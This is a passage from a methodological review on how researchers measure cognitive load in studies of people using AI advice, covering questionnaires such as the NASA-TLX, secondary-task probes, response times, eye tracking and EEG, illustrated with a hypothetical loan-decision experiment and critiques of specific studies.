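The TLX can therefore detect realistic differences, at least when people try all the versions and can compare them. The AI agents' forecasts were less convincing. They ranked the two altered versions of the email and shopping tasks in the opposite order from people, so the agents' ratings can't yet replace participants' ratings.

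Another reason to keep the TLX is that researchers can compare new scores with decades of earlier ones. Hertzum reviewed published studies and found an average score of 42. But the average varies by field and technology, and Hart says that nobody has found a general point at which workload becomes too high. A score of 43.3 on the loan screen is therefore ordinary, but that doesn't show the workload is acceptable. Babaei and colleagues accept that one experiment cannot invalidate an instrument, but their advice not to use the TLX by default still seems right, because many researchers who study AI advice are interested in thinking, and the TLX total covers much more than that.

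### Shorter and more specific scales

To measure mental effort alone, researchers usually use a single item that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. People rate on a nine-point scale how much mental effort they invested, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". This takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask for a rating after every loan.

The mental-demand scale of the TLX also works as a single item, but respondents use it to rate the task instead of themselves. Babaei and colleagues rightly criticise two of the CHI papers for using it alone to measure workload. For a study of cognitive load, though, a rating of how much thinking the task required is arguably a better measure than a total that includes physical activity. Researchers who use the item alone should call it a mental-demand rating, not a TLX score.

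The Single Ease Question comes from usability testing. After a task, people rate how difficult or easy it was on a seven-point scale. A high number means easy, which is the reverse of the other scales and matters when combining data. A loan study discussed later, in the section on AI advice and explanations, used this question. Asking about difficulty is reasonable, but a loan decision can seem easy because the AI has supplied an answer.

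None of these items separates the kinds of load, and neither does the TLX. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the total went up whether the content got harder or the presentation got worse. Researchers in education have written three sets of questions to tell them apart:

- Leppink and colleagues (2013) wrote ten statements for statistics classes, rated from 0 to 10. Three concern the complexity of the topic, three concern unclear instructions, and four concern how much the activity improved the student's understanding.
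- Klepsch and colleagues (2017) tried two approaches. In one, people learn what intrinsic, extraneous and germane load are and then rate each. In the other, they respond to plain statements, for instance about how many things they had to keep in mind at once, without hearing about the theory.
- Gerjets and colleagues reworded three TLX scales for lessons on a computer. Task demands stand for intrinsic load, the effort of finding one's way around the lesson for extraneous load, and the effort of understanding the content for germane load.

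Babaei and colleagues recommend the Paas, Leppink and Klepsch scales over the TLX for measuring cognitive load. The Leppink and Klepsch scales are a poor fit for some AI experiments because they assume that participants are being taught something. A statement that the activity improved one's understanding makes sense if the explanation is supposed to teach people how the AI works, but much less sense after 20 loan decisions that weren't meant to teach anything. Researchers can reword the statements, but the original evidence of validity then no longer covers them. They also have to decide whether the AI's advice is part of the task or part of the presentation, and participants may see it differently.

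### Rating each case or the whole session

A raw TLX takes 81 seconds, so giving one after each of 20 loan decisions would take 27 minutes. People would get faster with practice, but the ratings would still take up a lot of time in a short experiment. Most researchers will want to give the TLX once per block or once at the end.

*Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* found that a single rating of mental effort after a series of problems was higher than the mean of ratings given after each one, perhaps because the hardest problems come to mind most easily. Xie and Salvendy, whose framework Babaei and colleagues describe, distinguish the workload at each moment from its peak, its average and the total over the task. They argue that all of these influence a rating, though nobody knows how much each contributes.

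When participants rate their mental effort only once, after 20 loan decisions, some may base the rating mainly on a few hard decisions and others on the many easy ones. Asking one question about effort after every loan avoids this problem. The repeated question might also remind people to make an effort, so it is useful to compare them with a group that answers no questions until the end.

Researchers could also show people the task again and collect ratings then. NASA reports in the manual that pilots' ratings during a simulated flight correlated highly with ratings they gave later while watching a replay. In the loan experiment, participants could finish all their decisions, then look again at four of them and rate each one. This would avoid interrupting the decisions, but participants who have learned the outcomes by then may remember the effort differently.

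According to Hart, what people did just before a task can also influence their ratings. Babaei and colleagues tested this by giving participants an easy or a hard memory test before the typing task. The average raw TLX for typing was 49.9 after the easy test and 50.6 after the hard one. These similar scores suggest the earlier test had little influence, but the questionnaire also missed the difference in typing speed, so it may have missed this effect too.

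### Problems specific to AI advice

A participant who accepts every prediction without reading it can truthfully report almost no load. The ratings may look like those of people who did nothing. Babaei and colleagues mention two published groups who only had to wait and scored 12.0 and 14.8. Group averages make this hard to spot. If half the participants check the advice and score 60, and the other half copy it and score 15, the mean is 37.5, which is not close to anyone's score. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of the scores as well as the mean.

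The mental-demand scale is also ambiguous here, because it asks how much thinking was "required". Someone who copied the AI's answer might rate the thinking needed to assess the application, or only the thinking still needed after the AI had answered. A separate question, such as "How much effort did you put into checking the AI's prediction?", is clearer, though researchers would have to test it first.

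The performance scale has a different problem, because people may feel they performed better just because they had an AI. In the film-question study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to an AI that was usually wrong were far more confident than people without it. Suppose a loan participant rates their performance at 60 when working alone and at 20 with the AI, where lower means better, and gives identical ratings on the other five scales. The raw TLX falls by 6.7 points, and the AI appears to have made the work easier. Confidence could lower the other ratings too, since, according to NASA's instructions, some people feel the workload must have been low if they performed well. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the mean with and without the performance scale, and by comparing the performance ratings with participants' actual accuracy.

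It is also often unclear what people are rating. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, adapted the wording of the TLX to its setting. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding and connecting patient data, which are mostly part of the medical decision. Physical demand covers clicking, scrolling and interacting with the interface, and performance is success at the diagnostic task. Each question is sensible, but the total combines the burden of diagnosing a patient with the burden of using the software.

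*Advancing NASA-TLX* (2024) proposes a version for virtual and augmented reality in which people rate the "task" and the "technology" separately. A loan study could similarly ask for two mental-demand ratings, one for judging the applicant and one for making sense of the AI's output. Some of the work belongs to both, such as deciding whether the AI has misjudged a farmer's seasonal income. Even so, two imperfect ratings are easier to interpret than a single rating that participants understand differently.

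### Choosing an instrument

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Question | Instrument | When to ask | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much thought did people put into each decision? | Paas nine-point effort item | After each case | It doesn't show what the effort went into |
| How much thinking did the task seem to require? | Mental-demand scale on its own | After each case or block | People may rate the loan, the AI's output or both |
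| Does one version of the screen burden people more overall? | Raw TLX, with all six scales reported | After each block | Frustration or borrowed confidence may move the total |
| Did the task feel easy? | Single Ease Question | After each case or block | An easy task may be one that the AI did |
| Does the load come from the case or from the screen? | Klepsch or Gerjets items, reworded | After each block | The new wording needs testing |
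| Did the explanation help people understand the AI? | Leppink's items on understanding, plus a test | At the end | People may feel they understand when they don't |

For the loan experiment, a sensible minimum is the Paas item after every loan and the raw TLX after each block. If participants see both versions of the screen, in random order, they can compare the two, which the typists in Babaei and colleagues' experiment could not do.

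Babaei and colleagues also provide a reporting checklist. According to it, researchers should define workload, justify their choice of instrument, and state the number of points on the response scale, the medium, any weighting and any changes to the wording. They should also decide before collecting data whether to analyse the total score or the separate scales, and they should publish the anonymised answers.

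Before the main study, it's worth having a few people judge some obviously easy and obviously hard loan applications without any AI. If their load ratings don't differ between the two, the questionnaire is unlikely to detect the smaller effect of a bar chart.

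## Measuring load with response times and secondary tasks

Researchers can time participants as well as ask them about their effort, and most experiments on AI advice already record how long each decision takes.

### Decision time

High load is only one possible cause of a long decision time. A participant who spends 40 seconds on a loan may be checking the prediction, puzzling over the bar chart, reading a longer page or answering a text message. One who spends five seconds may have recognised an easy case or copied the AI's answer. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* (2010) groups completion time with accuracy and errors as a measure of performance on the main task, which seems right given how many things besides load affect completion time.

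Decision times are more useful when researchers split them by whether the advice was correct. Suppose participants with the bar chart take 24 seconds on average when the AI is right and 25 when it is wrong. People who check advice usually slow down when it looks wrong, so these times suggest that few were checking. If they take 24 and 36 seconds, the errors may have made them stop and think. But the AI may make more of its errors on harder applications, so researchers also need times from people who judged the same loans without AI. If those people also take 12 seconds longer on the loans the AI got wrong, the wrong advice probably isn't the cause.

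Researchers can next split the times by what participants did. The 36 seconds could combine 45 seconds when they rejected the wrong advice and 25 when they followed it. That would fit the idea that people who took time to check caught the error. But researchers control only whether the advice is right. Participants decide whether to follow it, so those who rejected it may simply be slower and more careful. Researchers can examine this by comparing each participant's times across cases.

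The sequential design allows a cleaner comparison because people answer before they see the advice. Researchers can time only the second stage and compare cases where the advice matched the first answer with cases where it didn't. Someone who switches to the advised answer after two seconds has probably not weighed the advice.

Response times include reading and interruptions, which researchers need to account for separately. They can show one group an equally long but uninformative text to measure how much of the extra time comes from reading alone. In an online study, the software can record when a participant leaves the browser tab, but this misses interruptions such as answering the door. A single long interruption can distort an average, so researchers should report medians or analyse the logarithm of the times.

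### The secondary-task method

A secondary task is a simple task that people do while making the decision. If both tasks draw on the same limited capacity, people should do worse on the simple task when the decision takes up more of that capacity. Researchers usually measure how long people take to respond to a signal, called a probe, and how many probes they miss.

The best-known version, the detection-response task, comes from research on distracted driving. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes the procedure. A light, sound or vibration occurs every three to five seconds, and the driver responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. A response counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. Earlier presses are presumably accidental, and later ones are treated as misses.

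In the loan experiment, participants would first respond to the probe while doing nothing else. They would then respond to the same probe while judging loans, both without AI and with an AI prediction and explanation. The averages might be:

| Condition | Response time | Cost over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 400 ms | |
| Probe during unaided decisions | 520 ms | 120 ms |
| Probe during decisions with explanations | 610 ms | 210 ms |

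Deciding alone slows responses by 520 − 400 = 120 milliseconds, and deciding with explanations slows them by 610 − 400 = 210, so the AI's output adds 90 milliseconds. That is a 17 percent increase in response time but a 75 percent increase in the slowdown, so a paper that reports a percentage should state which it means. Neither percentage measures the increase in load, because nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a given amount of load. The 90 milliseconds also combine the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so researchers need another condition with the prediction alone to isolate the explanation's effect.

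The baseline cancels out when the same people do both kinds of decision, but it matters when researchers compare different people. *A Systematic Review of Attentional Bias in Problem Gambling* describes a study in which problem gamblers responded 1.18 standard deviations more slowly than other gamblers to a light while playing a video lottery game. The researchers had not measured how fast the two groups responded without the game. When they repeated the study with a baseline, the overall difference was only 0.05 standard deviations. The studies had only 23 and 30 people, so chance may account for part of the change.

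A slow response can also mean that someone has too little to do. *Underload on the Road* reports that drivers on a real highway responded more slowly to vibrations when the car was partly driving itself than when they drove manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated session. The paper attributes this to a loss of vigilance. A loan participant who copies one prediction after another may also lose vigilance, and their slow responses to the probe could then be mistaken for a sign of high load. Repeating the baseline at the end of the session would help detect general tiredness, but not boredom that disappears when the loans stop.

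### Choosing the probe

The probe should avoid the senses and movements that the decision task uses. A participant reading a loan application may miss a flash in the corner of the screen, so a vibration or tone is better. Stojmenova and Sodnik report that people respond fastest to sounds, then to vibrations, then to lights, so researchers can't compare raw response times across studies that used different signals. The response can also interfere with the task, for example if participants have to press a button while typing.

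Pressing a button may be too easy a secondary task to reveal changes in load. *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners* cites work in which pressing a button in response to a red rectangle showed little or no change in listening effort, while judging the meaning of nouns was more sensitive. A harder secondary task has risks too. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) had crowdsourced participants memorise dot patterns as the secondary task, and found no difference in load between ways of presenting the Bayesian reasoning problems. It recommends adjusting the difficulty to each person, for instance by first finding the pattern size at which that person gets 75 percent right.

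Differences in people's abilities can also hide the effect of the main task. In *Assessing Cognitive Load on Web Search Tasks* (2010), response times to the probe were related to participants' cognitive abilities, not to the difficulty of the search. This is a good reason to have every participant judge loans both with and without AI. In *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, Klepsch and colleagues say that a secondary task can't identify the type of load. The extra 90 milliseconds could come from deciphering the bar chart or from thinking hard about the applicant.

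Results from usability testing are more encouraging. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* concludes that secondary tasks mostly worked and agreed with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, although two of the studies it reviews found no significant differences. But researchers use very different tasks and procedures, and *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) finds a clear lack of standardisation. Piloting with obviously easy and obviously hard loans is therefore as useful for a probe as for a questionnaire.

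### Interference and trading

The probe can change the behaviour that researchers want to study. Stojmenova and Sodnik had people drive in a simulator without probes and with three kinds of probe. All three kinds made acceleration less steady, and the probes also affected how long people took on another task they did while driving. Average speed hardly changed, and pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not differ significantly.

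Participants in a loan study who have to respond to a vibration every few seconds might accept the AI's advice just to have less to think about. To check for this, researchers should include some decisions without the vibrations. If participants follow 30 percent of the AI's wrong predictions without the vibrations and 45 percent with them, the vibrations have increased overreliance, and the measurement no longer reflects how people normally use the advice.

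Participants can also improve on one task by neglecting the other. Suppose a new layout cuts the response time from 610 to 540 milliseconds, while accuracy on the loans falls from 75 to 65 percent. The layout may have reduced load, or people may have neglected the loans to press the button faster. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) asked people to tap a memorised rhythm while steering a remote device, and told them that the steering always came first. Such an instruction helps, but participants may not follow it, so researchers still have to report performance on both tasks.

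In online studies, keyboards and browsers also delay responses by different amounts, but researchers can remove a constant delay by subtracting each person's baseline. Differences in attention are harder to correct for. *Doing Experimental Psychological Research from Remote* found that online participants responded more slowly than people in a laboratory in blocks with slow or uniform timing, but not in blocks with fast timing. Frequent probes may keep people alert at home, but they also interrupt the decision more often. For a study of 20 short loan decisions, it is probably safer to ask for an effort rating after each loan online and use the probe only in the laboratory.

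### A probe during AI-assisted work

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used the detection-response task with 20 computer science students, who pressed a button on the thumb when a small motor vibrated on the shoulder or arm. Each student read six pieces of Java code, three of them with access to Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen. They took a short quiz on each piece, always without the chatbot.

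Responses were 11.2 percent slower overall when students had access to the chatbot. The slowdown was 12.7 percent while they read the code and 6.9 percent during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly, and White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra load.

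That conclusion is too strong. The students filled in the NASA-TLX after the quiz, so their ratings may mostly reflect the effort of answering questions without AI, whereas the probe also measured load during the reading. With only 20 people, the questionnaire could also have missed a moderate difference. The title overstates the result too, since the ratings don't show that the work felt easier with AI.

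The slower responses are harder to dismiss. Only the AI condition involved typing, which interferes with pressing the button, but the researchers removed those periods, and the estimated slowdown fell only from 13.5 to 11.2 percent. Students also missed more probes with AI, about 7 percent compared with 3. Still, the statistical model allowed students to differ in their average speed but not in how much the AI slowed them, which can make a result from 20 people look more certain than it is. White and colleagues report no baseline for the probe alone, so we can't tell how much reading code without AI slowed responses.

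The cause is also uncertain. White and colleagues suggest that the students had to manage the chatbot as well as understand the code. Looking back and forth between two screens could also have contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that higher load can reflect engagement. For the quiz, they propose that students who had relied on the chatbot understood the code less well and had to work harder. This is plausible, especially as those students could reread the code during the quiz, but the equal scores neither confirm nor refute it.

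### Imposing load

Researchers can also use a secondary task to create load, by varying the task and observing how loan decisions change. When they use it to measure load, they vary the loan screen instead and observe how responses to the probe change.

To test whether cognitive load causes overreliance, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to remember a seven-digit number during each loan decision and the other half to remember a single digit. If the first group follows 50 percent of the AI's wrong predictions and the second group 35 percent, and the difference is too large to be chance, the heavier memory task caused it. Measuring load without varying it can't establish this. If people who report high effort also overrely more, difficult applications may have caused both.

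If randomly assigned explanations raise both load and overreliance, people may still have followed the advice either because they were overloaded or because the explanation was persuasive. A stronger design varies both the explanation and the memory task. If explanations cause overreliance by overloading people, they should probably increase it more among those who are also remembering seven digits.

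An imposed load such as remembering digits may affect decisions differently from reading a bar chart, because the digits are unrelated to the loan, while the chart provides information as well as taking capacity. The experiment also doesn't show how much load the ordinary loan screen creates. Researchers have to check that participants remembered the digits, because someone who gives up on them is no longer under load.

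The measured effect of load can also depend on which response researchers time. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people helped automated vehicles from a control desk, sometimes while doing a secondary task. The extra load made them slower to complete a request but not slower to react to it. A loan study that timed only the first click could miss a similar effect.

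In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) imposed load through conversation. A chatbot gave 1,648 people classic choice problems after either a simple or a complex dialogue. The simple dialogue asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The complex one described four artists in terms of one another. For example, the second performed twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much per show as the first. Participants then had to remember the fourth.

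People reported higher mental demand after the complex dialogue. In some of the problems, the complex dialogue also strengthened their tendency to be swayed by wording or to prefer the option presented as the status quo. It also asked people to give reasons for their preferences, so it differed in more than memory load. The chatbot didn't recommend anything, and whether people under load favour an AI's recommendation in the same way as a status quo option remains to be tested.

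Other researchers have looked at trust. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) reports evidence that load affects some of the ways people update their trust in an AI more than others. Such selective effects would be easy to miss with a single trust rating at the end of a session. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, study time pressure and cognitive load as separate influences on trust in algorithms. Separating them is sensible because a deadline also limits how much people can read.

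*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, varies task difficulty instead. Cao plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning and decision tasks each. The tasks are easy or difficult, and the AI's recommendation is correct or incorrect. The registered outcomes are accuracy and confidence, with no measure of load. The trial is due to end in February 2027 and has no results yet.

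Without a measure of cognitive load, the results will be harder to interpret, because a problem's difficulty affects more than load. Someone who would be right alone 90 percent of the time on an easy problem and 50 percent of the time on a hard one has more reason to follow the AI on the hard one, regardless of how much effort each takes. An effort rating after each task would help, as would a condition that keeps the problem the same and adds a memory task.

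### Estimating load from conversation records

Probes and memory tasks are impractical in work that lasts hours. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates load from the text of people's conversations with an AI. The researchers paid 34 finance professionals to spend up to ten hours valuing a fictional tyre manufacturer with GPT-4o. They divided the valuation into subtasks and labelled by hand where each came up in the conversations. Experts then graded the final reports on 101 subtasks.

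Lepine and colleagues estimate the intrinsic load of each subtask by scoring it on seven features, such as how much evaluation it involves and how much its parts depend on one another, and adding up the scores. Experts rated some subtasks, and an AI-assisted procedure estimated the rest. A message about several subtasks gets the average of their scores, so one that mentions subtasks scoring 11 and 13 has an intrinsic load of 12.

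The estimate of extraneous load depends on how well the AI's replies fit what the user is working on. If a user asks about projecting cash flows and the reply discusses how to choose comparable companies, the estimate goes up because the reply addresses a different subtask, even though both are part of valuation. The calculation compares the meaning of the texts numerically, using a map of finance concepts and a running record of the topics covered so far.

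The main analysis covers 1,178 participant-subtask pairs. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, a one-standard-deviation increase in extraneous load was associated with a grade about 0.47 points lower, compared with 0.15 points lower for intrinsic load. Greater use of the AI's content was associated with a grade 0.35 points higher. The drop associated with extraneous load was 0.61 points among less experienced professionals and 0.22 points among more experienced ones, where it was not statistically significant. Of the specific behaviors the researchers examined in the AI's replies, switching to a subtask the user hadn't raised was most strongly associated with poor work.

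Nobody randomly assigned the replies, so these are associations. A professional who is struggling may write confused prompts, receive confused replies and produce a poor report. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve load, is that a reply about the wrong subtask is less useful even to a person with unlimited working memory.

Lepine and colleagues compared their extraneous-load score with readability formulas and with a language model's estimate of load. The correlations were weak to moderate, at 0.30 for the language model and at most 0.39 for the readability formulas. This comparison used the score for single messages, which the researchers calculate differently from the score in the quality analysis. They did not check their estimates against a questionnaire, a secondary task or a physiological signal.

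They rightly describe the scores as proxies and recommend comparing them with established measures. Even if the scores agree with those measures, they will reflect what the conversation demands more than what the person does with it. A professional who skips a rambling reply gets the same score for it as one who reads every line.

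## Measuring load from the eyes, brain and heart

The eyes, brain and heart all respond to mental effort, so researchers can record them throughout a loan decision without interrupting it with questions. But light, movement and emotion also affect these signals, often more than thinking does.

### Pupil size

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates the diameter of each pupil, 60 to 200 times a second in the studies discussed here. Pupils widen when a person thinks hard, and people can't easily control this. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widening starts 100 to 200 milliseconds after mental processing begins and fades quickly once it ends.

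Pupils differ in size from person to person, so researchers compare each participant's pupils during the task with a baseline, often the average over a few seconds beforehand:

(task diameter − baseline diameter) / baseline diameter

If a participant's pupils measure 3.20 mm before the loan appears and 3.36 mm while the participant judges it, the pupils have widened by 0.16 mm, or 5 percent (0.16 / 3.20).

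The result depends heavily on the period researchers average over. Suppose a participant takes 30 seconds to decide and spends five of them comparing the AI's prediction with a first impression. If their pupils widen by 5 percent only during those five seconds, the average over the whole decision is 0.8 percent, which is easy to miss. Researchers who want to know how people react to the prediction should look at the few seconds after it appears.

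Light changes pupil size by several millimetres and mental activity by only 0.1 to 0.5 mm, according to *Cognition in the cockpit* (Rochon, Karran and colleagues, 2025). Bend and colleagues add emotion, age, lack of sleep, caffeine and alcohol as influences. Even when researchers control for all of these, wider pupils show only that a person is working harder, not whether the cause is the applicant's finances or an unreadable chart.

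A good baseline screen helps to separate the effect of light on pupil size from the effect of cognitive load. *Prediction of intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load with oculometric and biometric indicators* (Ekin, Krejtz and colleagues, 2025) used a blurred picture of the screen that participants were about to see. Among the 33 students in the study, average pupil dilation rose from 1.5 percent for the easiest mental arithmetic to 4.7 percent for the hardest. But in a visual search task, pupils were 2 to 4 percent smaller than at baseline, even in the hard version. The students were surely thinking more during the search than while looking at a blurred picture, so a negative dilation score doesn't mean that a task required no effort.

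Some researchers measure the rhythm of the pupil's fluctuations instead of its size. The Low-High Index of Pupillary Activity compares slow fluctuations with fast ones and should fall as effort rises. In Ekin and colleagues' data, it rose from 1.40 for the easiest arithmetic to 6.45 for the hardest. The index may still separate easy from hard tasks, but a researcher relying on the expected direction would have concluded that the hardest arithmetic took less effort than the easiest.

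### Fixations, eye movements and blinks

Eye trackers also record where people look. A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next. Researchers count both and measure how long fixations last and how far the eyes jump. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that long fixations indicate material that is hard to process and many saccades indicate searching and rereading.

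Whether load makes fixations longer or shorter depends on the kind of demand. Bend and colleagues describe research in which harder thinking led to longer and fewer fixations, while a more crowded or faster-changing display led to shorter and more frequent ones. If an explanation on a loan screen makes the participant think harder and also fills the screen with small bars, the two effects could cancel out and leave average fixation length unchanged.

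Ekin and colleagues trained a statistical model on eye, heart and skin signals. It told intrinsic from extraneous load with 98.6 percent accuracy, but low load from high with only 67.1 percent. All the intrinsic load came from mental arithmetic and all the extraneous load from visual search, so the model may have reached the higher figure simply by recognising which task a person was doing. The result gives no evidence that it could separate the two kinds of load within a single loan decision.

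Blinks are easy to count but hard to interpret. Adults blink about 12 times a minute. They tend to blink less while taking in visual information and more when their attention turns inwards or they get tired. A participant who blinks more when using the AI may be thinking about its prediction, getting bored or reading less.

### How an AI panel changes eye measures

Adding AI advice to a screen can change pupil size even if the decision takes the same effort. Suppose the advice appears in a white panel on a grey screen. The extra light shrinks a participant's pupils by 0.20 mm, while thinking widens them by 0.16 mm. If the researchers took the baseline of 3.20 mm without the panel, they now measure 3.16 mm, a change of −1.3 percent. They might conclude that the AI reduced load, even though the participant was thinking just as hard as without it.

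Researchers can avoid this by showing an empty panel of the same brightness during the baseline. The baseline is then 3.00 mm, and the change is 0.16 / 3.00 = 5.3 percent. The same effort gives 5 percent on the plain screen because the formula divides by a larger baseline there, so researchers should also report the difference in millimetres.

Screen layout also affects eye-movement measures. A panel at the edge of the screen causes long saccades, and a paragraph of explanation causes many short ones, because people read in small jumps. Adding a panel also changes the maximum of some scores. Gaze transition entropy, for example, measures how unpredictably a person's gaze moves between areas of the screen. Its maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of areas, so adding an AI panel as a third area raises it from 1 to 1.58. Rochon and colleagues describe the standard correction, which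 is to divide the score by its maximum.

Reading is harder to correct for. Researchers can limit their analysis to fixations on the loan application, which is identical in every condition. But participants who spend time on the panel may have less time for the application, as in the nurse-scheduling study, so fewer fixations on the application don't show that they thought less. The uninformative text suggested earlier as a control for response times would help here too.

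### Predicting load from eye signals

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eye signals can predict people's load ratings when an AI gives advice. In a laboratory, 54 participants each read evidence and judged 12 factual claims as true or false. They had no AI advice for four claims, correct advice for four and incorrect advice for four. To create the incorrect advice, the researchers reversed the recommendation but kept the length and format similar. After each claim, participants rated their load and confidence from 1 to 7.

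| | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reported load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Mean confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Participants reported significantly less load with correct advice than with incorrect advice or none. Load did not differ significantly between incorrect advice and no AI, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. Since the only answers were true and false, 82 percent accuracy with incorrect advice means people followed it only 18 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows how load changes when people mostly catch the AI's errors, and load could change quite differently when they don't.

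The eye movements were consistent with the ratings. Participants made fewer fixations and saccades on the evidence with correct advice than without AI. They examined the evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, probably because the evidence conflicted with the advice. Their pupils were larger without AI, which could reflect greater effort, but Sun and colleagues don't describe a pupil baseline or say whether they matched the brightness of screens with and without the advice panel.

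Sun and colleagues then trained seven types of model to predict from the eye signals whether a participant had rated a claim as high or low in load. They tested each model on participants left out of its training data. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the seven. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-load case above a randomly chosen low-load one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

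| Cases used for training and testing | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions together | 61–66% | 0.51–0.69 |
| No AI | 57–64% | 0.52–0.68 |
| Correct advice | 50–60% | 0.52–0.60 |
| Incorrect advice | 49–63% | 0.48–0.63 |

Even the best of these results is modest. Ratings equal to the median counted as high, so more than half the cases were probably in the high group. One model was right 62 percent of the time, with an AUC of 0.51, which is about what a rule that called every case "high" would achieve. Models that used only background information, such as age, AI literacy and a general tendency to trust technology, were right 64 to 68 percent of the time. Combining background information with eye data worked better, raising one model from 64 to 73 percent. But much of the models' accuracy evidently came from predicting who tends to give high ratings rather than which claims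 were demanding.

Accuracy was higher for predicting whether participants answered correctly, at about 79 percent for most models. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the eyes provide robust information. But a model that always predicted a correct answer would do just as well, because participants were right about 79 percent of the time. The AUCs for this task were between 0.49 and 0.62, which suggests that the eye signals contributed little.

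The differences between conditions are a problem for building a load detector. Suppose a detector trained on loan decisions without AI treats more than 80 fixations on the application as high load. When an AI panel is added, one participant glances at the application and copies the prediction. Another makes 50 fixations on the application and then stares at the panel, trying to work out why the AI's prediction differs from their own. The detector would report low load for both.

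Sun and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never trained a model in one condition and tested it in another. Each single-condition model also had only a third of the data, which could explain some of the weaker results. Still, eye measures were the most important predictors of load when the advice was correct, while participants' experience with AI became much more important when it was incorrect.

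Sun and colleagues recommend giving the model each person's condition as an input, including whether the advice is correct. Researchers can do this in an experiment, where they know the answers, but a bank can't, because it would already have corrected any predictions it knew were wrong. The approach also didn't help much here. A system that sent each case to a model trained for its condition was right 57 to 64 percent of the time, no better than the models trained on all the cases together.

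### Brain rhythms

Electroencephalography (EEG) records changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the recording into rhythms of different speeds and calculates the strength, or power, of each. Theta waves, at about 4 to 7 cycles a second, usually strengthen at the front of the head as a task gets harder. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, usually weaken further back. Researchers often divide theta power by alpha power to get a ratio that rises with load. If theta makes up 30 percent of the signal and alpha 20 percent, the ratio is 1.5. If a harder loan decision changes these shares to 36 and 18 percent, the ratio rises to 2.0.

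Blinks, jaw movements and poor electrode contact with the skin also produce voltage changes, which can be larger than those from the brain. Researchers filter out what they can and ask participants to keep still. Alpha also strengthens when people close their eyes or relax, so a low ratio can be a sign of drowsiness.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) used EEG to test whether people rely on AI differently when a decision is demanding. They recruited 45 people and kept the data of 34, excluding those who missed more than ten responses. Participants identified objects in 240 noisy images, choosing among four answers for each. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and had another six seconds to decide. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. For half of the images, it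 also displayed a heat map of the areas that had influenced its answer.

The researchers calculated the workload score from the first six seconds, before any advice appeared. An algorithm then sorted each person's decisions into high and low workload groups without data on image difficulty. For images the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the groups matched that classification 79 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The paper's equation divides theta by alpha, but its text describes the reverse. Anyone repeating the study needs to settle which is correct first, because the wrong choice would swap the high and low groups.

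Overreliance was much higher in the high-workload group. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong with how often they switched to a wrong one. The odds of keeping the correct answer were about a tenth as large under high workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, if people kept the correct answer 80 percent of the time under low workload, they would keep it about 29 percent of the time under high workload. Workload had no significant effect on how often people adopted correct advice, and the heat maps had no significant effect on either measure.

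People with AI advice were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the AI alone when it was high. Under high workload, they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

Part of the increase in overreliance comes from how the researchers counted it. People who began with a wrong answer counted as overrelying if they switched to a different wrong answer from the AI, but not if they kept their own. People start with more wrong answers on hard images, so these images add more cases that can only raise the overreliance rate. Restricting the analysis to people whose first answer was correct would avoid this, though an effect as large as the one reported might well remain.

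The study also doesn't show that workload causes overreliance. Someone who can't recognise an image has good reason to trust an AI that is usually right, however much effort they make. The EEG score reflects the effort of recognising the image, not of checking the advice, so it can't show whether people under high workload checked carefully and failed or didn't check at all. Zhang and Reicherts's point about overreliance in hard decisions, described earlier, is not independent evidence because they cite this experiment.

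EEG also restricted the task. People had to move as little as possible, answer within a fixed time and work without text, which would rule out an ordinary loan application. Only 6 of the 34 participants were women, partly because few women volunteered for a procedure that puts gel in the hair. Each person took part once, so nobody knows whether the scores would be similar on another day.

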